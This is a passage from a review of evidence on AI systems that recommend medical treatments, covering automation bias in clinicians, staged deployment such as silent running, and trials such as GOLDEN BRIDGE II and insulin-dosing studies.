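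P(patient i did better than patient j) = exp(Rᵢ) ÷ (exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ))

A one-point difference in total reward corresponds to a 73% chance that the patient with the higher total did better. Training gave more weight to pairs whose scores were far apart and to summaries with more information about sepsis treatment.

Three clinicians scored 150 of the summaries. The language model agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another (weighted kappas of 0.910 and 0.917). On test data, the learned reward correlated more strongly with patients' condition at discharge than a survival-only reward did (0.59 versus 0.41), but it was slightly less closely related to mortality.

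Tan and colleagues also trained treatment policies on several rewards and measured how far clinicians' doses were from each policy's recommendations. Patients treated more in line with the preference-based policy spent more days alive without organ support. Reassuringly, a random policy showed only weak or inconsistent patterns. But Tan and colleagues stress that these are associations. Sicker patients receive larger doses and recover more slowly. The study also found that patients whose treatment differed more from the policy had received more drugs. If the policy recommends low doses, this is partly a result of arithmetic and is weak evidence on whether those doses are better.

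The scale still contains value judgements. The lowest score is for patients who died after a rapid decline that treatment might have changed, and the next lowest is for those who died after a long illness that treatment could not reverse. This order makes sense for a doctor looking for preventable deaths, but a patient might prefer a quick death to weeks of organ failure. Any survival, even with severe unresolved complications, also ranks above any death. The scores reflect how clinicians described patients' care, and nobody asked the patients or their families whether they agreed.

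Researchers could ask patients to compare outcomes instead, but healthy people may not know how they would feel if they were ill, and very ill people may be unable to answer. Zhao adds that designers should be able to trace each part of a learned reward back to what people said they wanted. Without that record, a fluent summary from a language model could hide disagreement among those people.

### Should the system consider cost at all?

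Separating clinical advice from budget rules can protect patients from hidden rationing. The system first ranks treatments by their expected effects on health, with no cost in the reward. The hospital or insurer then applies a published rule about what it will fund. If the rule excludes the top-ranked option, the doctor can see this, tell the patient and appeal.

The separation is never complete, because the system learns from current practice, which already reflects what insurers were willing to pay for. Beggs and colleagues also warn that a rule applied to one treatment at a time can miss the best sequence. Patients who pay part of the bill may want advice that considers cost, because a drug that uses up their savings can harm them in other ways.

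Some doctors object to including cost because they believe their duty is to the patient in front of them. Supporters reply that money spent on that patient is not available for others. If a health service can gain a QALY elsewhere for £15,000, then spending £60,000 on a treatment that provides two QALYs means that other patients, who are harder to identify, lose four. Leaving cost out of the system doesn't avoid this problem, as the expensive plans in the *NEJM AI* study suggest, because it leaves the decision to whoever pays the bill, often after the doctor and patient have made their plans.

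The argument for including cost is therefore strongest when everyone can see how cost affects the recommendation. Designers can publish the price they put on a year of life, say who chose it, and show what the system would recommend if it ignored cost. In the £40,000 cap example, the patient would see option 2 listed first, with three years of expected survival and a note that the budget rule excludes it. The patient could then challenge the rule, which would be impossible if the system had simply recommended option 1.

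## Experiments on clinicians who receive the advice

A recommendation affects a patient only through a clinician, who may follow, change or ignore it. Most of the estimates described so far assume that clinicians follow the policy exactly. In practice, a clinician working with the system can do better or worse than either would alone.

Suppose that, in every 1,000 patients, following a system's good advice would save 20 who would otherwise die, and following its bad advice would kill 10 who would otherwise live. If doctors follow all of the advice, 10 more patients survive. If they follow half of the good advice and half of the bad, 5 more survive. If they follow 80% of the good and 20% of the bad, 14 more survive (16 − 2), which is better than the system could do alone. If they follow 40% of the good and 80% of the bad, the net gain is zero (8 − 8).

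A doctor's review protects patients only if the doctor catches bad advice without rejecting too much good advice. The main threat is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other information shows it is wrong. Rejecting good advice is harder to notice, because the patient still receives ordinary care.

### Wrong labels that physicians kept trusting

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians would learn from patients' recoveries that an AI classification was wrong. They used the survey platform Prolific to recruit people who said they worked as doctors, and analysed data from 105 in one experiment and 118 in another. The participants imagined treating a rare disease with a drug still under development. They saw 60 fictitious patients one at a time. Each was presented as having been classified by an AI, half as highly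 sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, they decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

The patients' labels had no bearing on recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, the drug had no effect, and 70% recovered with or without it. The physicians then rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues took the difference between the two recovery rates as the correct rating.

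| | Effective drug, "high" label | Effective drug, "low" label | Useless drug, "high" label | Useless drug, "low" label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients given the drug | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
| Average effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The labels had a large effect on treatment. The average gap between the two groups was 0.91 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.95 in the second. The gap in ratings was about 0.7 in both. In the first experiment, the only one to measure attitudes, physicians with a more favourable attitude to AI were no more likely to be misled.

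In the first experiment, the physicians' choices helped hide the AI's mistake. At the average treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 patients with a "high" label would recover, compared with 14 of the 30 with a "low" label, because more of the "high" group received an effective drug. A physician who counted recoveries without separating treated from untreated patients would have concluded that the AI was right.

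Sixty patients are also too few to prove that the labels were meaningless. A typical physician treated about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other, so chance alone could easily produce a gap of 20 percentage points between the two groups' recovery rates. It was therefore not unreasonable for physicians to keep giving the labels some weight. Their ratings of the useless drug are harder to defend, since patients recovered equally often without it. Some physicians may have based their ratings only on treated patients, 70% of whom recovered.

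Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the task was artificial. Participants reported their own profession, knew nothing about each patient except the label, and did not know whether anyone had validated the AI. The experiments also had no group without labels and no group with labels from a human expert. An earlier version with members of the public gave similar results without presenting the classification as AI-based, so physicians might trust any official-looking classification in the same way.

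### Advice from specialists and from language models

*Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), an October news article, reports that internal medicine faculty in a randomised study rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as advice from human specialists. They adopted it at nearly the same rate whichever source they believed it came from. This is reassuring if the two kinds of advice are equally good, but it doesn't show whether the doctors judged each recommendation on its merits or accepted whatever sounded competent. To find out, researchers have to include advice they know is wrong.

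*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of how wrong advice affects diagnosis. The 44 physicians, in Lahore, Pakistan, had all completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers. Each worked through six written cases and could consult a language model's suggestions. For half of the physicians, three of the six suggestions contained planted errors. That group averaged 73.3% on a diagnostic reasoning score, compared with 84.9% for the physicians who had error-free suggestions. If the three sound suggestions helped both groups equally, the first group scored about 23 points lower on each case with an error. Because all the physicians took the course, the trial can't show whether it reduced the effect of the errors.

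The trial also had no group without AI, so it does not show whether the error-free advice was better than none. Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center's *Better Together* (2025) describes a randomised trial that compared physicians using a chatbot with physicians using conventional resources on decisions about managing hypothetical patients. The chatbot group scored higher and spent nearly two minutes longer on each case. Their answers had the potential for mild-to-moderate harm 3.7% of the time, compared with 5.3% in the other group, while the potential for severe harm was nearly identical. Doctors can therefore benefit from a language model on average and still be vulnerable to its mistakes. Whether they benefit overall depends on how often the model is wrong and how serious its errors are.

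### Unsafe doses in a simulated intensive care unit

At Imperial College London's simulation centre, researchers studied treatment advice in a much more realistic setting. Thirty-eight intensive-care doctors entered a simulated ward with a mannequin, a vital-signs monitor, paper charts and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor assessed six patients with sepsis and chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour. The doctor then saw a recommendation that appeared to come from an AI but was written by the researchers, and chose again. Four of the six recommendations were safe, and two were extreme overdoses or underdoses, such as stopping the vasopressor for a man in severe shock after bowel surgery.

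The researchers asked the doctors whether they would stop each recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. The doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. They would have either stopped or sought a senior or second opinion on 92% of the unsafe recommendations, and let the other 6 or so of the 76 proceed without either check. Counting the requests for another opinion as stops assumes that the second doctor would have rejected the advice.

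If 50 of every 1,000 recommendations were unsafe, doctors who behaved this way would stop about 42 of the unsafe ones and 276 (29%) of the safe ones, so nearly nine in ten of the recommendations they stopped would be safe. Stopping safe recommendations does little harm if the doctors' own plans are just as good, but if the system's plans are better, it removes much of the benefit of using the system.

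Doctors also changed their vasopressor doses more after unsafe advice, by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. This was probably partly because the unsafe doses were further from what the doctors had first chosen. In one of each doctor's unsafe scenarios, the "nurse" tried up to three times to change the doctor's mind about stopping the recommendation. Thirty-six doctors did not change their minds, but two junior doctors who had been about to stop the recommendation let it go ahead.

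These results apply to errors that most specialists would recognise. Clinicians may miss subtler errors far more often. Hudes's *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?* describes a preprint in which physicians made many more harmful decisions when researchers had deliberately steered the advice towards harm, and almost none of the physicians detected the manipulation.

### Doctors who follow half the advice

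Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, used recommendations from a real model. They retrained the AI Clinician, the sepsis system described earlier, on newer records and built a display for it called AI Clinician Explorer. Twenty-four intensive-care clinicians thought aloud while deciding how to treat four patients from the records. The researchers picked moments when the model's recommendations differed from what clinicians had usually done. Each participant chose separately for fluids and vasopressors whether to start or increase treatment, reduce or stop it, or leave it unchanged.

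Participants made the same choice as the model about 42% of the time with the recommendation on screen and 33% of the time without it. There were only 24 unaided decisions, so the difference could easily be chance. Agreement with the choice that most senior physicians made unaided fell from 63% to 50%, but only six of the 36 decisions that departed from that choice matched the model on both fluids and vasopressors.

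The recordings show why. Seven participants ignored the advice throughout, three either accepted or rejected it as a whole, and two accepted some part of it every time. The other 12 negotiated, for example by accepting the vasopressor but not the fluid, changing a dose, or agreeing with the vasopressor but waiting a couple of hours to see whether fluid alone worked.

A policy's estimated value may not apply when clinicians follow only part of its advice. Suppose a policy starts vasopressors early so that the patient needs less fluid. A doctor who accepts the vasopressor but still gives the usual amount of fluid is following neither the policy nor current practice, so no estimate for either applies to the resulting treatment. Some experiments cannot detect this behaviour. For example, *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*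 (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) examined whether 68 health professionals, mostly nurses, accepted or rejected advice in 21 written cases.

Clinicians sometimes had practical reasons to reject the model's advice. One of its standard fluid doses was 75 millilitres over four hours, which one participant compared to "sprinkling water on her". Eleven participants wanted information the model did not have, such as an ultrasound scan or the effect of raising the patient's legs, a quick test of whether more fluid would help. Such a bedside test might settle a disagreement with the system better than more information about the system would.

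### Whether explanations help

One version of the display included a chart of the five measurements that had most influenced how the model classified the patient. Compared with a plain text recommendation, the chart raised clinicians' ratings of the AI's usefulness by 0.83 points on a seven-point scale and of its effect on their confidence by 1.08 points, but it did not increase agreement with the model. Sivaraman and colleagues could not say whether the extra confidence was justified, because nobody knows the best treatment for these patients. The chart also made some clinicians doubt the advice. One rejected a recommendation because the chart listed low blood urea as a reason, and the clinician could not see why that would favour fluids over vasopressors.

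In the intensive-care simulation, the researchers knew which advice was unsafe and had usable eye-tracking data from half of the doctors. These doctors looked at the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe (an average of 960 fixations, compared with 700 when it was safe). But they did not look significantly more at the explanations on the screen, or return to the patient's chart and monitor to work out what was wrong.

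Results from diagnosis are also discouraging. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) summarises a 2023 study led by Sarah Jabbour, in which 457 American clinicians assessed patients with acute respiratory failure. Systematically biased AI predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and showing them which parts of the X-ray the model had used did little to restore it. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study of nearly 800 people who used an AI tool for skin conditions. Persuasive explanations made laypeople trust the tool more, whether it was right or wrong. The effect was much weaker but still present in people with clinical training. These findings matter for treatment choices that doctors and patients make together.

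An explanation is more likely to expose an error if it contains a claim the doctor can check. Bihorac recounts that in one of the Lahore cases, the AI supported a wrong diagnosis by citing a nerve and muscle test that did not appear in the physicians' case notes. A display that linked each stated fact to its place in the patient's record would have shown that the test was missing. It would not help if the facts were all correct but the AI misjudged them.

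### Deciding first, showing uncertainty and offering options

Asking doctors to decide before they see the advice should make them less likely to adopt it without thinking, and it leaves a record of what they would have done without it. The intensive-care simulation used this order, as did two other studies. Goh and colleagues had 50 American physicians answer questions about a patient with chest pain, then reconsider after advice from GPT-4. *AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) studied 372 Danish primary care physicians. None of the three compared doctors who decided first with doctors who saw the advice first, so they show how advice changes decisions but not whether deciding first improves them. Comparing the 83% in the simulation with the poor results of Vinas and colleagues, who showed the label before each decision, would not isolate the effect of deciding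 first, because the two studies differed in almost everything else as well.

There is similarly little evidence on whether showing uncertainty helps. Vinas and colleagues suspect that physicians would have paid more attention to the recoveries if the AI had carried an "experimental" label, but they did not test this. All the doctors in the simulation knew that their system had no prospective validation. Most of them rejected the unsafe advice, but the warning's effect is unknown because there was no group without it. A warning also helps only if it appears more often when the advice is wrong. If a system's confidence scores are just as high for wrong advice as for right advice, showing them will reassure doctors even when the advice is wrong.

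A fair test of any warning has to include both good and bad advice, because doctors who became suspicious of all advice would catch every error but gain nothing from the system. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* included both. It randomised 72 physicians to work with or without a prompt meant to discourage uncritical acceptance, and three of the six recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 contained serious errors.

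AI Clinician Explorer provides some evidence on showing clinicians several options. Its last version ranked five treatments by predicted value and used colour to show how often clinicians had given each one to similar patients. The model often scored several treatments almost equally, which a single recommendation would hide. Some participants found it persuasive to see how often clinicians had chosen each treatment, while others worried that this would lead inexperienced doctors to copy common mistakes. Agreement with the model did not change, and participants rated these cases about one point harder on a seven-point scale than cases without AI. All participants saw the versions in the same order, so practice or tiredness could have affected these results.

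Of these safeguards, asking a colleague has the most direct evidence for treatment decisions. Doctors in the simulation wanted a second opinion in 40% of unsafe scenarios before they saw the advice and in 57% afterwards. Junior doctors asked much more often than senior ones. A hospital could limit a system to junior doctors who have a senior colleague within reach, though this would not help at night if the senior colleague is busy with another emergency.

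### What vignettes and simulation suites miss

Doctors' choices in these experiments could not affect any patient's health. The researchers called advice unsafe if a panel of specialists judged it so. This method works for gross overdoses but not for unfamiliar advice that might be better than current practice, and finding such advice is the main reason to build a reinforcement-learning system. A doctor who rejects it in a simulation looks careful, even though the same decision could deprive a real patient of a better treatment.

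Errors are also far more common in experiments than they should be in a hospital. A third of the recommendations in the simulation were unsafe, and the participants knew researchers were watching. A doctor who has seen 200 sensible recommendations in a row may check the next one less carefully, especially with several other patients waiting. The physicians in Vinas and colleagues' study also learned each patient's outcome immediately, whereas an oncologist may wait months for an outcome and then be unable to tell whether the drug or the disease caused it.

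The simulated decisions covered only the next hour. Doctors also had to set exact doses, although in practice they usually set a blood-pressure target and let nurses adjust the drugs. None of the experiments followed a whole treatment sequence. For the lung cancer patient, a system might recommend immunotherapy alone because its proposed sequence includes platinum chemotherapy if the cancer progresses. If the oncologist accepts the first step and a colleague chooses a different drug six months later, the patient receives a sequence that nobody proposed. Researchers would have to follow real patients over time to learn how often this happens and how those patients fare.

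## Silent running, patient trials and monitoring

A hospital can introduce a treatment-recommending system in stages, each giving the advice more influence over patient care. In the first stage, silent running, the system generates advice but the treating clinicians do not see it. A few clinicians then use the advice under close supervision. Finally, a randomised trial compares patients whose clinicians have the system with patients whose clinicians do not.

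The table applies these stages to a system that recommends drug doses for sepsis. The stopping conditions are examples, and a team would have to turn them into exact thresholds before starting.

| Stage | What the team measures | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Missing data, delays, crashes, and how often senior doctors judge a dose unsafe | Essential data are often missing, or reviewers find several dangerous doses |
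| Supervised use | How often clinicians follow, change or reject the advice, and what happens to those patients | The advice contributes to a serious injury, or clinicians accept doses that reviewers consider dangerous |
| Randomised trial | Deaths, side effects and recovery in both groups | An independent committee sees clear harm, clear benefit or little chance of an answer |

### What silent running can reveal

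Silent running can expose problems that a test on old records would miss. Joshi and colleagues cite a system that predicted obstructive hydronephrosis, a blockage that makes an infant's kidney swell. Its accuracy fell during a silent trial because the trial data differed from the development data in the infants' ages, the mix of left and right kidneys, and the data format. They think that comparing the two groups of patients beforehand could have saved time.

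A planned stroke study shows the limits of silent running. *Real-time prospective (shadow mode) validation of an AI-based clinical decision support system* is the protocol for a study at three hospitals, where a system will predict each patient's disability at three months under four strategies: clot-dissolving drugs, a procedure to remove the clot, both or neither. It will update the predictions as scans arrive, while doctors treat the patient as usual. The researchers will be able to check only the prediction for the treatment each patient receives, because the outcomes under the other three strategies will be unknown. Because a dedicated researcher will enter the data, the study also can't show whether a busy stroke team would have time to do so.

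### The AI Clinician at the bedside

MedPath's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System*, a copy of the registry entry for the XP1 study, describes a plan by the AI Clinician's developers at Imperial College London to run the system silently at two London hospital trusts. Senior intensive-care doctors first state the fluid and vasopressor doses they would give a patient they are not treating. They then see the AI Clinician's doses, state their own again and rate the system's doses on a scale from "certainly too low" to "certainly too high". The team also records delays, crashes and how often essential data are available.

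XP1 excludes patients whose doctors have decided against vasopressors or don't expect them to survive for 24 hours. This avoids penalising the system when its recommendations conflict with a decision to limit treatment that may not appear in its data. But it also means XP1 can't show what the system would recommend if someone used it on such patients by mistake.

In XP2, the system moves to bedside computers in four intensive care units. MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2* lists a planned enrolment of 64. The doctors state whether the system's recommended dose looks right, whether they will change their prescription because of it, and whether they would intervene if a machine were about to give it. The simulation study described earlier included almost the same final question. XP2 has no control group, and its stated purpose is to test whether the system can run in a working unit before a large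 randomised trial.

No results from XP1 or XP2 appear to have been published, and public records don't make clear how far either study got. The XP1 entry still lists that study as recruiting, while the XP2 entry describes it as finished. According to AI Analytics' *AI Clinician XP2*, XP2 was due to end in June 2023, but its status is now "unknown" and the entry hasn't been updated since February 2023. Neither registry entry specifies a result that would stop the study. This matters more for XP2, because doctors may change a patient's treatment in response to the advice.

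According to an estimate in the XP1 entry, the AI Clinician could reduce deaths by 10% in relative terms. If 30% of patients die under current practice, this would lower mortality to 27%. A randomised trial would need about 7,100 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, so a study of XP2's size could find technical faults and some dangerous doses but not a benefit of this size.

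### AMIE and the "phase 1" label

AMIE, Google's conversational system, has been used more directly in real care. The clinic study described earlier, comparing its plans with physicians', appeared in *The Lancet* on 8 October 2026, according to Libnanews' *AMIE* (2026). It enrolled 114 people who had booked an appointment at a Boston clinic for a new, non-emergency problem. Between April and November 2025, 98 of them both talked with AMIE by text and saw their clinician.

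A doctor watched every conversation live and could stop it if the patient was in danger, became very distressed or asked to stop, but no doctor had to. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports that the supervisors flagged one hallucination (information AMIE had made up) and clarified clinical points in five cases. One clinician judged a conversation mildly harmful because AMIE's mention of lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system, could have frightened the patient.

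There were no stops in 98 conversations, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. If AMIE caused a dangerous situation once in every 1,000 conversations, a study of this size would have a 91% chance of including none. The researchers tested AMIE together with its supervisors, so the result doesn't apply to a clinic that uses AMIE without them.

Clinicians returned questionnaires for 60 of the 98 appointments and had read AMIE's report before 44 of them. They said the report had helped them prepare for 33 of those 44 appointments and might have changed their approach in 25. These answers suggest that some clinicians found the report useful, but they don't measure whether patients did better.

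The oncologist Vinay Prasad has criticised a recent *Lancet* study of AI that was described as a phase 1 trial. He doesn't name it, but his description fits the AMIE study. Phase 1 is the first stage of testing a drug in people, when researchers usually look for a safe dose. Prasad accepts that the power to stop a conversation partly justifies the label, but he objects that nobody was looking for a dose and that patients already ask chatbots about their health. He considers an uncontrolled study uninformative and wants researchers to randomise patients to care with or without AI, then measure an outcome that matters to patients, such as 30-day mortality.

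Prasad is right that an uncontrolled study like this cannot show benefit. Most people with a new minor complaint feel better within a few weeks whether or not they talk to a chatbot first, so only a control group could show whether AMIE made a difference. But an uncontrolled study can show that a system isn't ready. If the supervisors had stopped 20 of the 98 conversations, the researchers would have known to fix AMIE before going further. Prasad also writes that he has yet to see a randomised study of the kind he wants, although at least one large one had already appeared.

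### GOLDEN BRIDGE II and guideline-based advice

That trial, GOLDEN BRIDGE II, tested a decision-support system for ischaemic stroke at 77 Chinese hospitals. *Effect of a clinical decision support system on stroke care quality* (Zhang, Ding and Jing, 2026) reports that 38 hospitals received the system and 39 continued with usual care. The system used AI to analyse brain scans, classified the cause of the stroke and recommended treatments supported by published evidence. According to Beijing Tiantan Hospital's *GOLDEN BRIDGE II*, the system was intended to improve adherence to guidelines and prevent further strokes and heart attacks.

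| Outcome | Hospitals with the system (11,054 patients) | Usual care (10,549 patients) | Adjusted result (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New stroke, heart attack or vascular death within 3 months | 2.9% | 3.9% | Hazard ratio 0.74 (0.58 to 0.93) |
| The same events within 12 months | 4.0% | 5.5% | Hazard ratio 0.73 (0.56 to 0.95) |
| Quality measures met | 91.4% | 89.8% | Odds ratio 1.21 (1.17 to 1.26) |

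The three-month difference means one fewer event for about every 95 patients. Disability, deaths from all causes and bleeding did not differ significantly between the groups. A doctor who rated the trial for JournalWise, a service that appraises medical research, found the lack of improvement in disability slightly odd, but another rater noted that the system mainly targeted preventing further events. Disability after a stroke depends largely on the damage already done. Even if every prevented event would have disabled the patient, the disability rate would have fallen by only about one percentage point.

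A gain of 1.6 percentage points in the quality score does not easily explain 26% fewer events. The score combined eight measures from the start of the hospital stay and five from discharge, according to NeuroNews' *AI-based decision support system helps improve post-stroke vascular outcomes at three months*. A few measures, such as giving an anticoagulant to a patient with an irregular heartbeat, may matter much more than the rest. Classifying the stroke's cause correctly may also have improved treatment in ways the score didn't measure. Some of the difference could be due to chance or to the hospitals themselves.

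Physicians at the hospitals with the system also received training in using it, so the trial can't separate the effect of the training from those of the scan analysis and the treatment advice. BMJ Group's *Offers a more efficient and scalable method for improving stroke care* lists the technology company Beijing Ande Yizhi Technology among the funders. It also notes that differences in care between hospitals and after discharge may have affected the results.

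This is the strongest evidence so far that AI-supported treatment advice can prevent serious events. It supports using AI to help doctors give treatments shown to work in earlier trials. It does not show that a policy learned from hospital records can find better treatments than those in the guidelines, which was the aim of the AI Clinician.

### Insulin trials

Most patient trials of AI systems that adjust treatment repeatedly have tested insulin dosing. These trials assess a whole series of decisions, but for only one drug.

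The best known trial is ADVICE4U, which Nimri, Battelino and colleagues (2020) reported in *Insulin dose optimization using an automated artificial intelligence-based decision support system*. The participants were 10 to 21 years old, had type 1 diabetes and used insulin pumps. Every three weeks for six months, either the system or a physician adjusted their doses remotely. Healio's *AI-based decision support tool optimizes insulin use for youths* (2020) gives 54 participants in each group, but *Utility and precision evidence of technology*, a later review, gives a total of 122.

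Participants in the AI group spent 50.2% of the time within the target glucose range, compared with 51.6% in the physician group. The difference, about 20 minutes a day, met the trial's test for non-inferiority, which shows that the system could do this job about as well as physicians. But both groups still spent about half the day outside the range, so the trial doesn't show that either the system or the physicians controlled glucose well. *Transparency and Validity of Artificial Intelligence Applications in Pediatric Diabetes* adds that the AI group had fewer severe adverse events, but the developers did not fully disclose the algorithm. Readers therefore can't tell how much of the algorithm came from data and how much from rules written by experts.

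*Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* describes RL-DITR, a reinforcement-learning system trained on a model of how patients' glucose responds to insulin. Before using it to treat 16 hospital patients, its developers had reviewers compare its doses with doctors' doses without knowing which were which. During the trial, average glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, and no patient had severe hypoglycemia.

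The trial had no control group, so it can't show how much of that fall was due to RL-DITR. People with diabetes often enter hospital when their glucose is unusually high, and regular meals and close attention from staff would probably have lowered it anyway. The safety result is also weak, since no severe lows in 16 patients is compatible with a true risk of up to about 17%. The developers call the trial a proof of concept and say the results warrant larger studies.

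*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* reports a randomised trial that compared another AI system with senior physicians in 149 adults with type 2 diabetes. The system was non-inferior at controlling glucose and did not increase adverse events. But treatment lasted only five days and took place on three specialist diabetes wards, according to EMJ's *Is AI Safe and Effective in T2D Insulin Titration?* On a surgical ward with no diabetes specialist, the system might help more, or staff might be slower to notice a mistake.

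A system can show a benefit more easily against a simple tool than against a specialist. *A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses in adults* reports a 12-week trial in 84 adults with poorly controlled type 1 diabetes. Half used an app that revised their insulin doses every week, and half used a calculator that did not adapt to them. HbA1c, a measure of average glucose over about three months, fell by 0.40 percentage points more in the app group. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.05 to 0.75, so the true benefit could be very small.

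A similar comparison found no benefit for ABC4D, a system that adapts doses based on similar past situations. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* describes a crossover trial in which each person used both ABC4D and an ordinary calculator for 12 weeks. Among the 33 people analysed, time in range rose by 0.1 percentage points with ABC4D and by 1.9 points with the calculator, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants accepted 78.7% of ABC4D's suggested meal doses and 93.5% of the calculator's. Accepting more of ABC4D's doses might have improved its result, but would have worsened it if people were rejecting doses that were wrong.

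None of these insulin studies shows that a learned policy helps patients live longer. The randomised trials suggest that some systems can adjust insulin about as well as specialists for a limited time. That would be useful where specialists are scarce, but the trials provide little evidence about policies for sepsis or cancer, where a mistake can take much longer to notice.

### Ten trials in intensive care

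In *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care*, Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho (2026) searched for randomised trials of systems meant to influence decisions in real time. They found ten, with about 100,000 patients in total. Five tested AI and five tested other computerised decision support.

Eight of the ten trials improved at least one aspect of care, such as how early staff noticed a patient getting worse or how closely they followed a protocol. Only two reported lower mortality. One tested a sepsis prediction model and the other an early-warning system. Both flagged patients at risk and left the choice of treatment to clinicians, so the results provide little support for a system like the AI Clinician, which recommends specific doses.

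### Randomising hospitals or patients

If researchers randomise individual patients, the same doctor may treat some with the AI's advice and others without it. The doctor may learn from the advice and start to treat the control patients differently. Suppose the advice lowers mortality from 20% to 16%, but doctors treat a quarter of the control patients as if they had received it too. Mortality in the control group falls to 19%, and the measured benefit is three points instead of four. The trial would then need about 1.8 times as many patients to detect the benefit.

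Randomising whole hospitals, as GOLDEN BRIDGE II did, largely avoids this problem. But patients at the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes, so each one adds less information than a patient randomised individually. With m patients per hospital and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, a trial needs more patients by a factor of:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

In GOLDEN BRIDGE II, the confidence interval for the hazard ratio was 0.58 to 0.93. If the patients' outcomes had been independent, an interval based on the number of events would have been about 0.64 to 0.86. The difference implies a design effect of about 2.6, so the 21,603 patients provided roughly as much information as 8,000 individually randomised patients would have.

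Hospitals also usually know which group they are in before they enrol patients, so staff with a new system may recruit different kinds of patients than staff without one do. Researchers can reduce this risk by enrolling every eligible patient or by having someone outside the hospital select the patients.

### Which patients and outcomes to count

A trial of a learned policy can miss a real benefit if the policy usually agrees with doctors. Suppose it gives different advice for 20% of patients and lowers their mortality from 20% to 15%. Mortality across all patients would then fall from 20% to 19%. A trial that included everyone would need about 49,000 patients for an 80% chance of detecting this difference.

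Researchers could instead ask doctors to record their plan first and randomise only the patients for whom the system disagrees. They would then need to screen about 9,000 patients to randomise about 1,800. For a treatment sequence, a patient could enter the trial at the first disagreement and stay in the same group for later decisions. Randomising patients again at each decision could answer more detailed questions but would require a larger trial. Asking for the plan first takes time and may make doctors think more carefully than in ordinary practice.

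The main analysis should count every randomised patient in the group they were assigned to, even if their doctor ignored the advice. Leaving out patients whose doctors rejected it would bring back the selection bias that randomisation prevents, because doctors may reject advice more often for the sickest patients. Zhao recommends stating in advance when clinicians can override a system and how the analysis will handle overrides.

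The choice of outcome depends on what the system is supposed to achieve. Doctors' adherence to a protocol is easy to measure, but the intensive-care trials show that it can improve without any clear effect on patients. Deaths matter much more, but detecting a difference in them requires large trials. A combined outcome, like the one in GOLDEN BRIDGE II, provides more events, but readers need to see each component separately because preventing a minor stroke matters less than preventing a death. Prasad also suggests length of stay, but days alive and out of hospital would be a safer measure, for the reasons given earlier.

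### When the model changes during a trial

GOLDEN BRIDGE II enrolled patients for two and a half years, which is a long time for software to go unchanged. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* reports that AMIE used Gemini 2.5 in its clinic study. The results appeared in *The Lancet* almost a year after the last patient took part. Prasad complains that AI systems have all changed by the time researchers publish a comparison of them.

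The simplest way to handle model updates during a trial is to freeze the model until the trial ends. This makes the result easy to interpret but may leave patients with outdated advice. A protocol can allow minor changes, such as fixing a display that crashes. If a new version gives different treatment advice, researchers can record the date of the change and compare patients treated under each version with control patients treated during the same period.

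Each version needs to be compared with controls from the same period. Suppose version one runs in winter, when mortality is 20% with or without the advice, and version two runs in summer, when it is 16% with or without it. Comparing the versions directly would suggest that the update saved four lives per 100 patients. Comparing each with its own controls would show that neither had any effect. The team has to correct any dangerous fault immediately, even if that makes the analysis less tidy.

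Joshi and colleagues suggest adaptive trials, whose rules let researchers change the design as results arrive, but warn that even these may not keep up with AI. They also mention micro-randomisation, in which a program decides at random, many times for each person, whether to intervene. This suits phone reminders to exercise, whose effect researchers can measure the same day, but would not suit a choice between two cancer drugs whose effects last for months.

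Reporting standards exist for most of these issues. SPIRIT-AI covers trial protocols, CONSORT-AI covers trial reports, and DECIDE-AI covers small early studies in live care. Under CONSORT-AI, for example, researchers should state which version of the algorithm they used, how they handled poor-quality input data and how people interacted with the system. Munoz and colleagues found that reports of the intensive-care trials often left out the algorithm version, the origin of the training data and how staff interacted with the system. Without these details, a hospital can't tell whether the product on sale is the one the researchers tested.

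### Monitoring after launch

A successful trial shows that a system helped its patients under the care available at the time. Even widespread use does not guarantee that a system works. The Epic Sepsis Model, a warning system that many American hospitals adopted, detected only 33% of sepsis cases in an independent validation, according to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*. Only 12% of its alerts were correct, so staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one with sepsis.

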